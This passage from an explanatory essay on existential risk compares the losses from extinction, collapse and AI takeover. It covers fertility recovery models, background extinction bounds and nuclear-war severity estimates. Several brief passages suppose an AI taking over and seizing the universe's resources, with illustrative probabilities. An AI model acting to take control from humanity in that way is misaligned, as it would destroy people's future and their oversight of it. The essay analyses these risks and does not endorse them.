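Timing is the simplest reason that *L* might vary between hazards. If one hazard would end humanity a century earlier than another, it would eliminate one more century of human life. That loss is negligible out of Bostrom's ten million centuries, but it would be a fifth of the total if humanity could expect only five more centuries.

What comes after humanity may matter more. The supplement to *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays on improving the long-term future, considers a pandemic that kills every human but spares other species. The Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe. Either civilisation might recover some of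 the lost value. An AI that took over, spread through space and used the resources there for nothing worthwhile could prevent both outcomes.

An AI takeover could also be less bad than a pandemic. Greaves points out that even an AI without feelings might create many beings with good lives, in which case humanity's extinction need not be an existential catastrophe. The value of *L* for a takeover depends on what the AI would do afterward, which is a separate question from how likely it is to take over.

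Permanent losses short of extinction raise the same difficulty. In the next example, also invented, each loss is given as a share of *L*, the loss from an extinction that leaves nothing of value behind.

| Catastrophe | Outcome probability | Share of *L* lost | Risk as a share of *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic that kills everyone, with possible successors | 0.15% | 60% | 0.090% |
| Permanent world dictatorship | 0.12% | 70% | 0.084% |
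| AI takeover that leaves nothing of value | 0.10% | 100% | 0.100% |

The AI takeover has the lowest of the three probabilities but the highest risk. Unequal losses reverse the order of two risks only if the losses differ by a larger factor than the probabilities do, and here the probabilities are close together. In the earlier table, nuclear war was a hundred times as likely as an asteroid to cause extinction, so extinction by asteroid would have to be more than a hundred times as bad to rank higher. An analyst can therefore often rank risks without knowing *L* exactly, but should check any pair whose probabilities are within a factor of two or three.

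### Whether survivors would recover

Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025), accept Parfit's ethics but challenge his assumption about recovery. They divide the share of all present and future lives lost to a disaster by the share of present lives lost. For extinction, both shares are 100%, so the ratio is 1. If later generations make up for the losses from any smaller disaster, its ratio is below 1, as Parfit's argument requires.

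Only one of three standard models of fertility clearly gives that result. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. A disaster leaves more land and income for each survivor, so people have more children and the population grows back to its old limit. In a second model, social norms determine family size regardless of income. If a disaster kills half the population, the population is permanently half as large as it would have been, even if it grows, and the ratio is exactly 1.

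In the third model, named after the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, a disaster affects births in two opposing ways. Survivors are richer, which encourages them to have children, but scarce labour also raises wages, so parents give up more income for time spent on children. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, the second effect is larger after disasters that kill more than about 13% of people. The ratio peaks at just under 2.4 for a disaster that kills about 35%, which implies a permanent population loss of more than 80%. Alexandrie and Eden present this only as evidence that such cases could exist.

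Their most general result needs no calibration. Suppose a nuclear war kills half of humanity and destroys half of the world's factories, buildings and other capital. Each survivor has as much capital as before, so wages don't change and neither does the number of children people choose to have. The population stays at half of what it would have been.

On this reasoning, if Parfit's first war destroyed 99% of the capital along with 99% of the people, it would prevent 99% of all future lives. Extinction would prevent only the remaining 1%, which reverses his ranking of the two gaps. Severity also couldn't have just two values. A 1% chance of a war that permanently halves the population would have an expected loss of 0.5% of *L*, five times that of a 0.1% chance of extinction.

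The Malthusian model offers the best defence of Parfit's argument. Most economists consider it irrelevant to modern fertility, which has fallen as incomes have risen. Alexandrie and Eden allow that it might apply again, for example if evolution favoured people who want large families, or if a growing machine economy ran short of energy or land. Over Bostrom's billion years this seems quite likely, since any population that keeps growing must eventually reach some limit, but if fertility stays low, the population may never get near one. The models are probably a better guide to the next few centuries than to the next million years, and Parfit's argument depends mostly on the longer period.

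Low fertility could also shrink *L* without any disaster. Thorstad cites a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which global fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Bostrom's conservative case has at least 300,000 times as many future people.

### Continuing risk and the size of the loss

Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives also assumes that humanity, having avoided one catastrophe, lasts the full billion years. *High risk, low reward* drops this assumption. In its simplest model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century brings the same chance of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving the first *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

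*v* × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. If this were the risk of extinction and it stayed the same every century, humanity could expect to survive five more centuries. At a risk of 20% per century, it could expect to survive four more centuries, and at 0.1%, nearly a thousand.

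A high risk in every century therefore lowers the expected value of surviving this one. If the risk is 20% per century, surviving this century gives an expected five centuries of value, including this one. Halving this century's risk to 10% adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, which is worth half a century. If the risk is 2% per century, survival gives an expected fifty centuries, and halving this century's risk adds one percentage point, which is also worth half a century. In this model, people who think the risk is high have no more reason to halve this century's risk than people who think it is low.

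The two terms of the risk formula are then no longer independent. Thorstad applies this criticism to a 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, which separately estimated how often biological catastrophes would occur and how much loss of life each would cause. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. In their most favourable model, a $250 billion programme that cut biological risk by 1% would cost between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved.

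Thorstad recalculated the cost with a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, and it rose to between $50 and $200. If the programme lowered biological risk only in the present century, the cost rose to between $250 and $1,000.

The usual reply is that the risk won't stay high. Humanity may be passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", after which better institutions, advanced AI or settlements around many stars could bring the risk close to zero. Even a small chance of this keeps *L* large. Someone who gives a 99% chance that humanity has five centuries left and a 1% chance that it has ten million should expect just over 100,000 centuries. To bring *L* down to an ordinary size, Thorstad would need to show that lasting safety is almost impossible, not just unlikely.

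*High risk, low reward* agrees that a time of perils could rescue the argument if it is short and the later risk is very low. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity will probably die out before it ends anyway.

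Thorstad sees little evidence for a short dangerous period. People who think the present is dangerous mainly cite new technology, and technology will keep advancing. Appeals to growing wisdom are vague about how it would reduce risk by so much. He also examines Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. In the model, danger comes from consumption, whereas the people most worried about extinction usually blame technologies such as AI and engineered viruses. Thorstad leaves aside the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period, which some of his critics consider the strongest.

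These are good reasons not to count on safety, but they don't make safety so unlikely that the long future stops dominating the average. Someone can still refuse to let a small chance of an immense future decide everything. That is an objection to maximising expected value, not to the estimate of *L*.

### What a smaller loss changes

None of this changes the ranking of extinction risks as long as *L* shrinks by the same factor for each. Reducing the expected future from ten million centuries to five centuries divides the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids by two million each. The reduction does matter to a government comparing asteroid detection with malaria prevention, because the benefits of preventing malaria don't shrink with *L*. For the same reason, it affects any comparison between extinction and disasters that leave survivors.

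The effect is greatest if only present lives count. Some "person-affecting" views in ethics come close to this, since they hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist can't be harmed by missing out on life. With 8 billion people alive, two quite different risks are then equal:

- a 1% chance of a disaster that kills 800 million people: 1% × 800 million = 8 million expected deaths
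- a 0.1% chance of extinction: 0.1% × 8 billion = 8 million expected deaths

If only present lives count, the disaster is ten times as likely as extinction and a tenth as severe, so an analyst who reported only the chance of extinction would leave out half of the total risk. If the survivors of the disaster recover fully, adding Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives makes extinction more than a million times as large a risk as the disaster. Adding 25 billion instead, the middle of Geruso and Spears's range, makes it only about four times as large. Anyone who counts only present lives therefore needs a risk curve or a lower threshold, such as the collapse of civilisation, which Baum prefers for other reasons.

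### How much surviving futures differ

MacAskill thinks that futures without an existential catastrophe vary too much to share one category, as they do under Maxipok. He writes the expected value of the future as roughly *S* × *F*. *S* ("Surviving") is the probability of avoiding a nearly worthless future this century. *F* ("Flourishing") is the expected value of the future if we avoid one, as a percentage of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve.

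His illustrative figures are 80% for *S* and 10% for *F*. Removing all risk to survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would add as much as removing all risk to survival.

The 10% figure for *F* is much less certain than the arithmetic. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse support it by arguing that one serious moral mistake could waste most of the value of an otherwise pleasant world. For example, future people might mistreat digital minds or let a few owners claim the resources of space. They model value as a product of many factors, so a low score on one factor greatly reduces the total. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that factors between zero and one can never produce a future of negative value, although such futures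 are easy to imagine. If negative futures are likely enough, *L* could be small or even negative, and preventing extinction might do no good on average.

MacAskill and Assadi give an example in which following Maxipok does harm. Terrorists with advanced biological weapons pose a 1% risk of extinction. A strong world government would eliminate the risk, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable. If a good future is worth 100 units, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Someone who looked only at the probability of catastrophe would still choose the government.

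MacAskill and Assadi argue that justifying Maxipok requires believing that nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or extremely good. One argument for this is that any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to ideal. They reply that a permanent dictator might learn what is good and not care. Another argument is that value has an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would approach. They reply that badness probably has no matching lower limit, which would leave a long tail of terrible futures. A third argument is that the best uses of resources are vastly better than all others, so a civilisation either adopts them or achieves almost nothing by comparison. But different groups may control different parts of space, and the total value could then fall anywhere between those extremes.

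A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the forum version of the essay, replies that Bostrom offered only a rule of thumb, which can be useful without always being right. The commenter also suggests that a weaker belief might be enough to support the rule, namely that most things that could permanently lock in a worse future would destroy more than 90% of the future's value. They would then count as existential catastrophes themselves, and the world government, with its 5% loss, would be an unusual case. Another commenter adds that rival countries could more easily agree not to end the world than on which values should shape it.

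The dispute matters more for choosing policies than for ranking hazards. If extinction by asteroid and extinction by nuclear war would each eliminate the same range of possible futures, the average of that range is a common *L*, which cancels when the two risks are compared. But *L* remains in the comparison when a policy changes the futures themselves, as the world government does.

Even when we only want to rank hazards, the futures at stake may differ. MacAskill imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and *F* at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and *F* at 1%. The average *F* is 10%. But 95% of the catastrophes occur in the badly run world, so preventing one saves a future worth only 1.9% on average.

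Nuclear war may well follow this pattern, since bad government makes it more likely. The chance that a large asteroid is on course for the Earth does not depend on government, so if nobody could deflect it, preventing the impact would save an average future worth 10%. If the two outcomes were equally probable, extinction by asteroid would then be about five times as great a risk as extinction by nuclear war. AI could be an exception in the other direction. MacAskill notes that if computers can do far more with a given amount of processing than people now expect, an AI takeover becomes more likely, but the future it would destroy could also be more valuable.

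## Setting severity at collapse or global catastrophe

People who give most weight to present lives, or who doubt that survivors of a disaster would recover, have a reason to set the severity threshold below extinction. Authors disagree about how low to set it. Bostrom and Ćirković's minimum for a global catastrophe is ten million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, whereas the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm requires the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, according to *Extinction of the human species*. A tenth is now about 800 million people, 80 times Bostrom and Ćirković's minimum. The gap widens as the population grows, and inflation lowers the real value of $10 trillion.

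Other authors set the severity threshold at the collapse of civilisation. In a summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Baum attributes this threshold to Beard and colleagues, although their wide definition could also cover a disaster that civilisation survives.

*Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) describes collapse as a large loss of a population's cultural and technological development, with or without a large loss of life. A disaster can therefore kill a tenth of humanity without causing a collapse, or cause one while killing fewer people. The table compares two real pandemics with three invented disasters. The COVID-19 figure is the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths, cited in *For the Good of the Globe*.

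| Event | Ten million deaths or $10 trillion | A tenth of humanity | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in 2020–2021, about 15 million deaths | Yes | No | No |
| 1918 influenza, 1–5% of humanity | Yes | No | No |
| Power failures that cost $12 trillion and kill 1 million | Yes | No | No |
| Pandemic that kills 1 billion but leaves institutions working | Yes | Yes | No |
| Breakdown of trade and government that kills 500 million | Yes | No | Yes |

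### The case for a lower threshold

Unlike estimates of extinction risk, estimates of the risk of smaller disasters can be checked against past events. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023) uses simulations to estimate a 2–3% annual chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19. Baum cites a 2016 estimate by Fan, Jamison and Summers of 1.6% a year for pandemics that kill 0.1% of humanity, which is about 8 million people today.

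The advantage fades quickly as the threshold rises. To estimate the chance of a disaster larger than any on record, researchers often assume a mathematical shape for the distribution of death tolls and extend it beyond the data. Beard and colleagues found studies that assumed a power law for deaths from biological attacks and an exponential distribution for deaths from influenza pandemics. Under a power law, the probability falls by the same factor each time the death toll doubles, whereas under an exponential distribution it does so each time the toll rises by a fixed number of deaths.

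Suppose the data show a 3% annual chance of a pandemic that kills at least 10 million people and a 2% chance of one that kills at least 20 million. A power law and an exponential distribution can both fit these two figures exactly. For at least 800 million deaths, the power law gives 0.23% a year and the exponential gives less than one in a quadrillion. The better evidence therefore mostly supports estimates for thresholds near ten million deaths. Baum notes that no advanced global civilisation has ever collapsed, so an analyst who lowers the threshold from extinction to collapse still has no direct precedent.

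Lower thresholds are also closer to the decisions governments have to make. A health ministry needs a plan for a pandemic that would kill millions of its citizens, even if humanity is sure to survive. Some public health researchers use a threshold that depends on how well society can respond. *For the Good of the Globe* quotes a definition of "global catastrophic biological risks" as sudden, widespread disasters that governments and the private sector could not control even by working together. This threshold is relevant to policy, but it shifts as the ability to respond changes, so better vaccines could mean that the same virus no longer qualifies.

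Some researchers want a definition that people with different ethical views can share. People who disagree about the value of unborn generations can still agree on whether a billion people have died. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, objects that the field's historically dominant approach relies heavily on total utilitarianism, transhumanism and strong longtermism. These are, roughly, the views that we should maximise total welfare, that we should use technology to transcend human limits, and that the far future matters most. The critique calls this approach too morally unrepresentative and asks how researchers should study catastrophe under moral uncertainty.

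A death toll still involves value judgments, because someone has to decide that deaths are the right thing to count and how many are enough. If Bostrom and Ćirković's two minimums are meant to be equally bad, they imply a value of $1 million per life.

A low threshold also has a drawback, because most disasters that pass it may pass it only narrowly. Under the power law above, only one in 13 pandemics that kill at least 10 million people would kill at least 800 million. A reader who saw only the 3% annual chance of a "global catastrophe" might imagine something far worse than the typical case, which would be closer to COVID-19.

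### Baum's criticism of *The Precipice*

The remaining reason for a lower threshold is doubt that civilisation would recover, and Baum and Toby Ord disagree about this. Baum (2022), in *Book Review*, called Ord's *The Precipice* an excellent contribution but thought Ord was wrong to emphasise only the most extreme scenarios and to believe so strongly that civilisation is resilient. He also criticised the book's use of quantitative risk analysis.

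Ord's *The Precipice* is about extreme scenarios, which is the best answer to the complaint about them. His definition of existential catastrophe excludes a disaster that killed most people if the survivors eventually recovered, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article on the book. Ord can leave such a disaster out and still regard it as terrible.

This answer makes the complaint about resilience more important, because if survivors might not recover, some collapses are existential catastrophes on Ord's own definition. Baum uses a weight, *w*, for the expected long-term loss from a catastrophe as a share of the loss from extinction. If a permanent collapse is as bad as extinction and a full recovery leaves no long-term loss, *w* for a collapse is the chance that the survivors never recover.

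Baum says that Bostrom and Ord argue only briefly that survivors would very probably recover, and that a longer analysis he and several colleagues published in 2019 is less optimistic. Bostrom also thinks repeated cycles of collapse and recovery are unlikely, because humanity would either die out or become advanced enough to be fairly safe. Baum offers a possible counterexample from R. D. Loper, in which severe solar storms strike every few centuries and destroy each electronic civilisation before it can spread into space. The example is weak, since Baum observes that existing studies don't suggest such storms would cause a collapse. But other hazards could have the same effect, and he concludes that it may be wrong to assume a weight near either 0 or 1.

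To leave collapse out of the calculation, Ord would need to be confident that nearly all collapses end in full recovery. Suppose that this century has a 0.1% chance of a disaster that kills everyone and a 2% chance of a collapse with survivors. If 95% of such collapses end in full recovery, the other 5% add 0.1% to the chance of existential catastrophe, as much as direct extinction does. The recovery rate would have to be perhaps 99% or more for collapse to be left out, and nobody has evidence that good about an unprecedented event. Baum's criticism is therefore strongest where collapse is much more likely than extinction, and it has little force where a hazard would kill either everyone or relatively few.

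If only the near future counts, recovery hardly matters. For that case, Baum suggests a weight of about 0.5 for a disaster that kills half of humanity.

### Facts and values in "existential catastrophe"

Baum's threshold equation from 2020 compares severity with a fixed minimum. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, broadly agreed with him but were concerned that terms like "existential catastrophe" can be both normative and non-normative. A non-normative term describes what happens, such as the failure of governments and power grids, while a normative term like "the loss of most of humanity's potential" also judges how good or bad it is.

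Suppose two forecasters agree there is a 2% chance that a single government will take permanent control of the world, and they agree about how it would rule. One thinks life under it would be nearly as good as any likely alternative, and the other thinks it would be almost worthless. Both would answer 2% if asked for the probability of a permanent world government, but if asked about an existential catastrophe from this cause, the first would answer zero and the second 2%. More evidence about governments would not settle this difference, because they disagree only about how good life under that government would be.

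Two years after this exchange, Baum adopted an openly normative definition. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* defines a global catastrophe as an event severe enough to significantly reduce the long-term expected value of human civilisation. That could include a long delay in settling space, even if humanity's survival was never in doubt. The definition resembles the one Greaves prefers for existential catastrophe, and Baum considers it arguably more precise about values than its rivals. But an analyst using it must settle some hard ethical questions before estimating any probability. It is easier to define the outcome by observable events, estimate its probability, and then state separately how bad it would be. Readers with other values can then keep the probability and change only the judgement of severity.

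### Experts who rejected the question

Even an observable threshold can be hard to use if experts refuse to consider it. Beard and colleagues describe an unpublished study in which the risk researcher David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about "a natural infectious disease that kills 1 billion people". That is about 67 times the death toll of COVID-19 in its first two years. The specialists had little training in probability and tended to dispute that such a disease could ever occur.

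Manheim pointed out that other natural events could have catastrophic effects and challenged the experts to give a fundamental reason why a disease could not. He then asked what properties such a disease would need, which produced useful answers and reasonable consensus. Only one expert still called the outcome impossible, arguing that public health measures would always be enough to stop it. The experts refused to let him quote them because they thought even discussing such extreme events could damage their reputations.

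Their first reaction was poor evidence that the probability was zero, since most of them abandoned it when Manheim asked for reasons. Their later answers also need some caution, because Manheim had asked them to prove that something was impossible, which is very hard, and because imagining a disaster in detail can make it seem more likely. The holdout at least gave a reason that others could examine. It concerned the response to an outbreak, so it was a claim about the conditional probability of the outcome, not about whether a dangerous new disease would appear.

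People who study catastrophes answer such questions more readily. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. The median participant gave a 5% chance that a natural pandemic would kill more than a billion people before 2100 and a 0.05% chance that one would cause extinction. For engineered pandemics, the medians were 10% and 2%. By these estimates, engineered pandemics were twice as likely as natural ones to kill more than a billion people but 40 times as likely to cause extinction. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median chance of about 1% that natural pathogens would kill a tenth of humanity and 0.0018% that they would cause extinction.

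### Natural hazards and the length of the record

Many researchers think that natural hazards pose much less risk than human-made ones, partly because humanity has survived them for so long. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated how high the annual risk of natural extinction could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. Their calculation covers all natural causes together, including undiscovered ones.

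They assumed a constant extinction rate, μ, so the chance of surviving for *t* years is

P(survival) = e^(−μ*t*)

At an extinction rate of about 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity's chance of surviving for 200,000 years is only one in a million, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of survival is one in ten, and they consider it likely that the true rate is below this too. If they start from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago, the rate that gives a one-in-ten chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000 a year. These odds are the chance of our survival at a given rate. To calculate the chance that the rate is that high, someone would also need to say how likely each rate seemed before considering the record.

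Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this bound is biased because only survivors can calculate it. If science takes a long time to develop, anyone who looks back will see a long record, even if most species like ours die young. They assumed that the ability to study the past arises by chance, at various rates. Even when that ability was extremely slow to arise, the one-in-a-million bound rose only from about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000 a year. If extinction were very common, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually early and would see a short record. The bound fails if science always takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because biological and cultural change involve chance.

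Baum argues that the result applies to the wrong outcome, though he does not dispute the correction for survivorship. Hunter-gatherers had no global civilisation to lose. Civilisation of any kind has existed for only about 10,000 years, and its modern global form is much younger. The table shows the formula's results for records of different lengths. The first two rows are Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' results, and the other two extend their method to Baum's case, using 200 years as a rough age for industrial civilisation.

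| What has survived | For how long | Annual risk at which survival has a one-in-ten chance | Annual risk at which survival has a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Civilisation somewhere on Earth | 10,000 years | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 720 |
| Industrial civilisation | 200 years | 1 in 87 | 1 in 15 |

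The risk of a natural collapse is surely far below 1 in 87 a year, but industrial civilisation's survival so far is not enough to establish that. An analyst also needs to study the hazards themselves and how modern societies would cope with them.

Solar storms show the difference most clearly. A flare large enough to cause mass extinction might occur once in 20 million years, if the Sun can produce one at all. Studies estimate that a storm like the one in 1859, which disrupted telegraphs, occurs about once every 100 to 500 years. For most of human history, such a storm would have done almost no harm. Today it could damage power networks, satellites and pipelines, and some studies estimate losses in the trillions of dollars. Larger storms struck in 660 BCE, 775 CE and 994 CE, and nobody has examined closely what one of that size would do now. Humanity survived all these storms before power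 grids existed, so its survival is not evidence that the grids would withstand them.

Volcanoes are similar, though less extreme. Baum cites an annual probability of about 1 in 17,000 for a "super-eruption" of at least a trillion tons. Researchers once thought that one of these, at Toba in Indonesia about 75,000 years ago, nearly wiped out humanity, but more recent archaeological and climate research suggests a milder event. That is good evidence that people can survive such eruptions, but it is little help in judging how a world that depends on long-distance trade in food would cope. Baum expects that asteroids too small to cause extinction could still cause a collapse, and smaller asteroids hit more often. He has proposed that analysts start to consider global catastrophe at a diameter of 100 metres, whereas the asteroid linked to the extinction of the dinosaurs was about ten kilometres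 across.

For pandemics, Baum also challenges the bound on extinction. A prehistoric disease could have wiped out one isolated group and left no trace, whereas air travel could now spread such a disease everywhere. Manheim (2018), in *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, likewise argues that the chance of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than earlier analyses suggest, because the historical record is selective and the risk changes over time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues partly agree. They limit their bound to risks that have stayed constant or fallen, and mention that modern technology could spread a natural disease further. Medicine and a larger, more widely spread population tend to lower the risk. *Extinction of the human species* considers a natural pandemic very unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction, and its author knows of no credible account of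 how one could be.

For exploding stars, it makes little difference whether the threshold is collapse or extinction. Baum cites an annual probability of about three in a billion for an explosion that threatens the Earth, and present-day civilisation could not survive one. Nearly every explosion that caused a collapse would also cause extinction, so the two outcomes are about equally likely.

Baum has shown that natural collapse could be much more likely than natural extinction, but not that it is likely. He calls his conclusions tentative and leaves the size of the risk to later work. The bound on extinction remains useful for hazards that have not become more dangerous. If the chance of natural extinction is below 1 in 87,000 a year, it is below about 0.1% a century. With a 1.6% chance each year, a pandemic that kills 0.1% of humanity has about an 80% chance of occurring at least once in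 a century. Both figures could appear under the heading "natural catastrophic risk", although they refer to different severities.

### How to write a usable threshold

A threshold needs a unit, an amount, a time window and a rule about recovery. "Deaths" is too imprecise a unit. By early January 2022, official statistics showed about 5.5 million deaths from COVID-19, but Baum cites an estimate of 12.7 million that allowed for undocumented cases. Only the higher count would make the pandemic a global catastrophe under the ten-million threshold. For a war or famine, it is usually better to count excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the disaster. About 60 million people die in a normal year, so a threshold of 600 million total deaths in ten years would be met without any disaster.

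The death threshold can be a fixed number or a share of the population. A share must be tied to a date, because the population may change between the forecast and the start of a war. A study of collapse should use measurable signs of it, such as a fall in world output or the loss of electricity in most countries, rather than assume that a given number of deaths will cause it.

The time window consists of the period in which the hazard must begin and the period in which harm counts. A war in 2049 might kill 300 million people at once and another 600 million through famine over the next eight years. It would pass a threshold of 800 million deaths only if the author counted deaths after 2050.

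If severity depends on recovery, the author has to define recovery and say how long to wait for it. Jhrosenberg writes in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* that the Forecasting Research Institute used an outcome that included extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", and that one test for such a collapse was world output of less than $1 trillion a year, about a hundredth of output in 2022. World output is easy to measure, but no one can observe that a collapse is unrecoverable until a very long time has passed, so estimates of unrecoverable collapse depend heavily on judgment.

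Two complete thresholds for nuclear war might read:

- at least 800 million excess deaths worldwide within ten years of the first detonation, in a war that begins before 2050, whether or not society later recovers
- a fall in world output to below a tenth of its 2025 level, after inflation, that results from a war that begins before 2050 and lasts for at least a hundred years

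## Estimating what happens after the hazard strikes

After choosing a threshold, an analyst still has to estimate the conditional probability of the outcome (P₂ in Baum's threshold equation). No nuclear war has killed a tenth of humanity, so there are no cases to count. Researchers instead rely on judgement, break the outcome into a chain of smaller steps, study how survivors might live, or use records of smaller disasters.

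For nuclear war, these methods produce estimates that differ by factors of hundreds, thousands and in one case millions. Some of these estimates are of different things, but even estimates of the same outcome differ considerably.

### Ord's split for nuclear war

The simplest method is to guess each term directly. In a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at 2%:

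5% × 2% = 0.1%

Ord had expected a higher figure before he did the research for his book.

The 2% covers both extinction and permanent collapse. Ord uses "collapse" to mean a world with no civilisation anywhere, as 15,000 years ago, and he finds it hard to see how a war could do that. Nuclear winter is the main known mechanism. Carl Sagan thought it could cause extinction, but the scientists now working on it don't suggest that it would. People in New Zealand or south-eastern Australia could fish, and Ord sees no clear reason why industrial society would break down there, even without new microprocessors from China.

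He is mainly concerned about effects that nobody has modelled. Nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years before anyone proposed that they could cause a nuclear winter, so scientists may have missed other mechanisms too. A future arms race could also produce ten or a hundred times as many weapons. These are good reasons for a figure above zero, but they don't justify choosing 2% over 0.2% or 10%.

The chance of recovery alone could greatly change the estimate. Ord reports that some people think humanity would have a 99.9% chance of recovering from a collapse, while others think there is a 90% chance that it would not. If one full-scale war in ten caused a collapse, the chance that such a war led to a permanent collapse would be 0.01% for the optimists and 900 times higher, at 9%, for the pessimists. Ord responds to the pessimists by pointing out that civilisation arose independently more than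 five times. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, replies that the industrial revolution happened only once.

Ord splits his 10% estimate for AI in the same way. He gives a 50% chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. The split lets people update one term without re-estimating the other. For example, someone who now considers such AI nearly certain, but keeps Ord's 20%, would get a product of about 20%.

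### Oman's estimate for nuclear winter

The climate scientist Luke Oman, who co-wrote a 2007 study of nuclear winter, put the conditional probability at 0.001% to 0.01%, according to a database of existential risk estimates (Aird, 2020). Ord's 2% is 200 to 2,000 times as high, but Ord and Oman started from different events and asked about different outcomes.

| | Ord | Oman |
|---|---|---|
| Starting event | Any full-scale nuclear war in the next century | A nuclear winter from 150 million tonnes of soot |
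| Outcome | Extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential | No humans left alive |
| Routes to the outcome | All, including unknown effects and larger future arsenals | The effects of that winter |
| Conditional probability | 2% | 0.001–0.01% |

Both estimates could be right. Even if every full-scale war produced that much soot, multiplying Ord's 5% by the top of Oman's range would give a 0.0005% chance of extinction through nuclear winter, 1/200 of Ord's 0.1%. The rest would have to come from unrecoverable collapse, larger arsenals and unknown effects, which Ord stresses.

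Oman based his estimate on the Toba eruption, which he thought might have cooled the climate about as much and for about as long. Our ancestors must have survived many eruptions of that size over tens of millions of years, so he inferred that the chance of extinction from any one of them was low. He expected survivors to live mainly by fishing and farming with little fertiliser or fuel, especially in the Southern Hemisphere, where the cooling would be milder.

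This comparison is weaker now that researchers think Toba was a milder event. If the cooling was modest, humanity's survival is poor evidence that people would survive a severe nuclear winter. Oman's range also looks too narrow for his uncertainty. He gave a 1–5% chance that the effects in the Southern Hemisphere would be materially worse than Toba's. If one in a hundred of those cases ended in extinction, they alone would put the probability of extinction between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2,000, which is at or above the top of his range. Oman said that he had never made such an estimate before and could be far off.

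### Current evidence on severity

Scientists still disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would put into the upper atmosphere. In a 2022 study cited in Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, Xia and colleagues estimated that over 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Reisner and colleagues predicted less soot and milder effects in a 2019 study.

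How much this dispute matters depends on the threshold. A war between India and Pakistan would easily pass a threshold of 800 million deaths on Xia and colleagues' figures, but might fall well short if Reisner and colleagues are right. The dispute matters much less for extinction, because even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion people alive. According to the review, nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats.

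The path from a war to famine has at least five steps: weapons start fires, fires produce soot, soot cools the climate, cooling reduces harvests, and poor harvests cause deaths. The National Academies found that uncertainties compound along such a path. If the estimate for each step were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of 243. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and a typical combined error would be a factor of about 12 (3 to the power √5). Climate and crop models alone also can't show how governments would distribute the remaining food or whether the survivors would rebuild.

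Severity is easier to estimate for some other hazards. If a particle accelerator created something that destroyed the Earth, everyone would die, so the conditional probability of extinction would be 100% and all the uncertainty would be in the hazard probability. The review reports estimates of that probability for one accelerator that range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million. For asteroids, severity is the harder term to estimate. Astronomers have tracked most of the large ones and put the chance of an impact by one over a kilometre wide at about 1 in 120,000 in the next century, but scholars disagree about whether anyone would survive even a ten-kilometre asteroid.

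Scientists can sometimes describe how a hazard would cause harm before it exists. In 2024, a group of biologists called for a halt to research towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. They thought these bacteria would probably resist predators and evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. This argument is about severity and doesn't include an estimate of how likely anyone is to make and release the bacteria.

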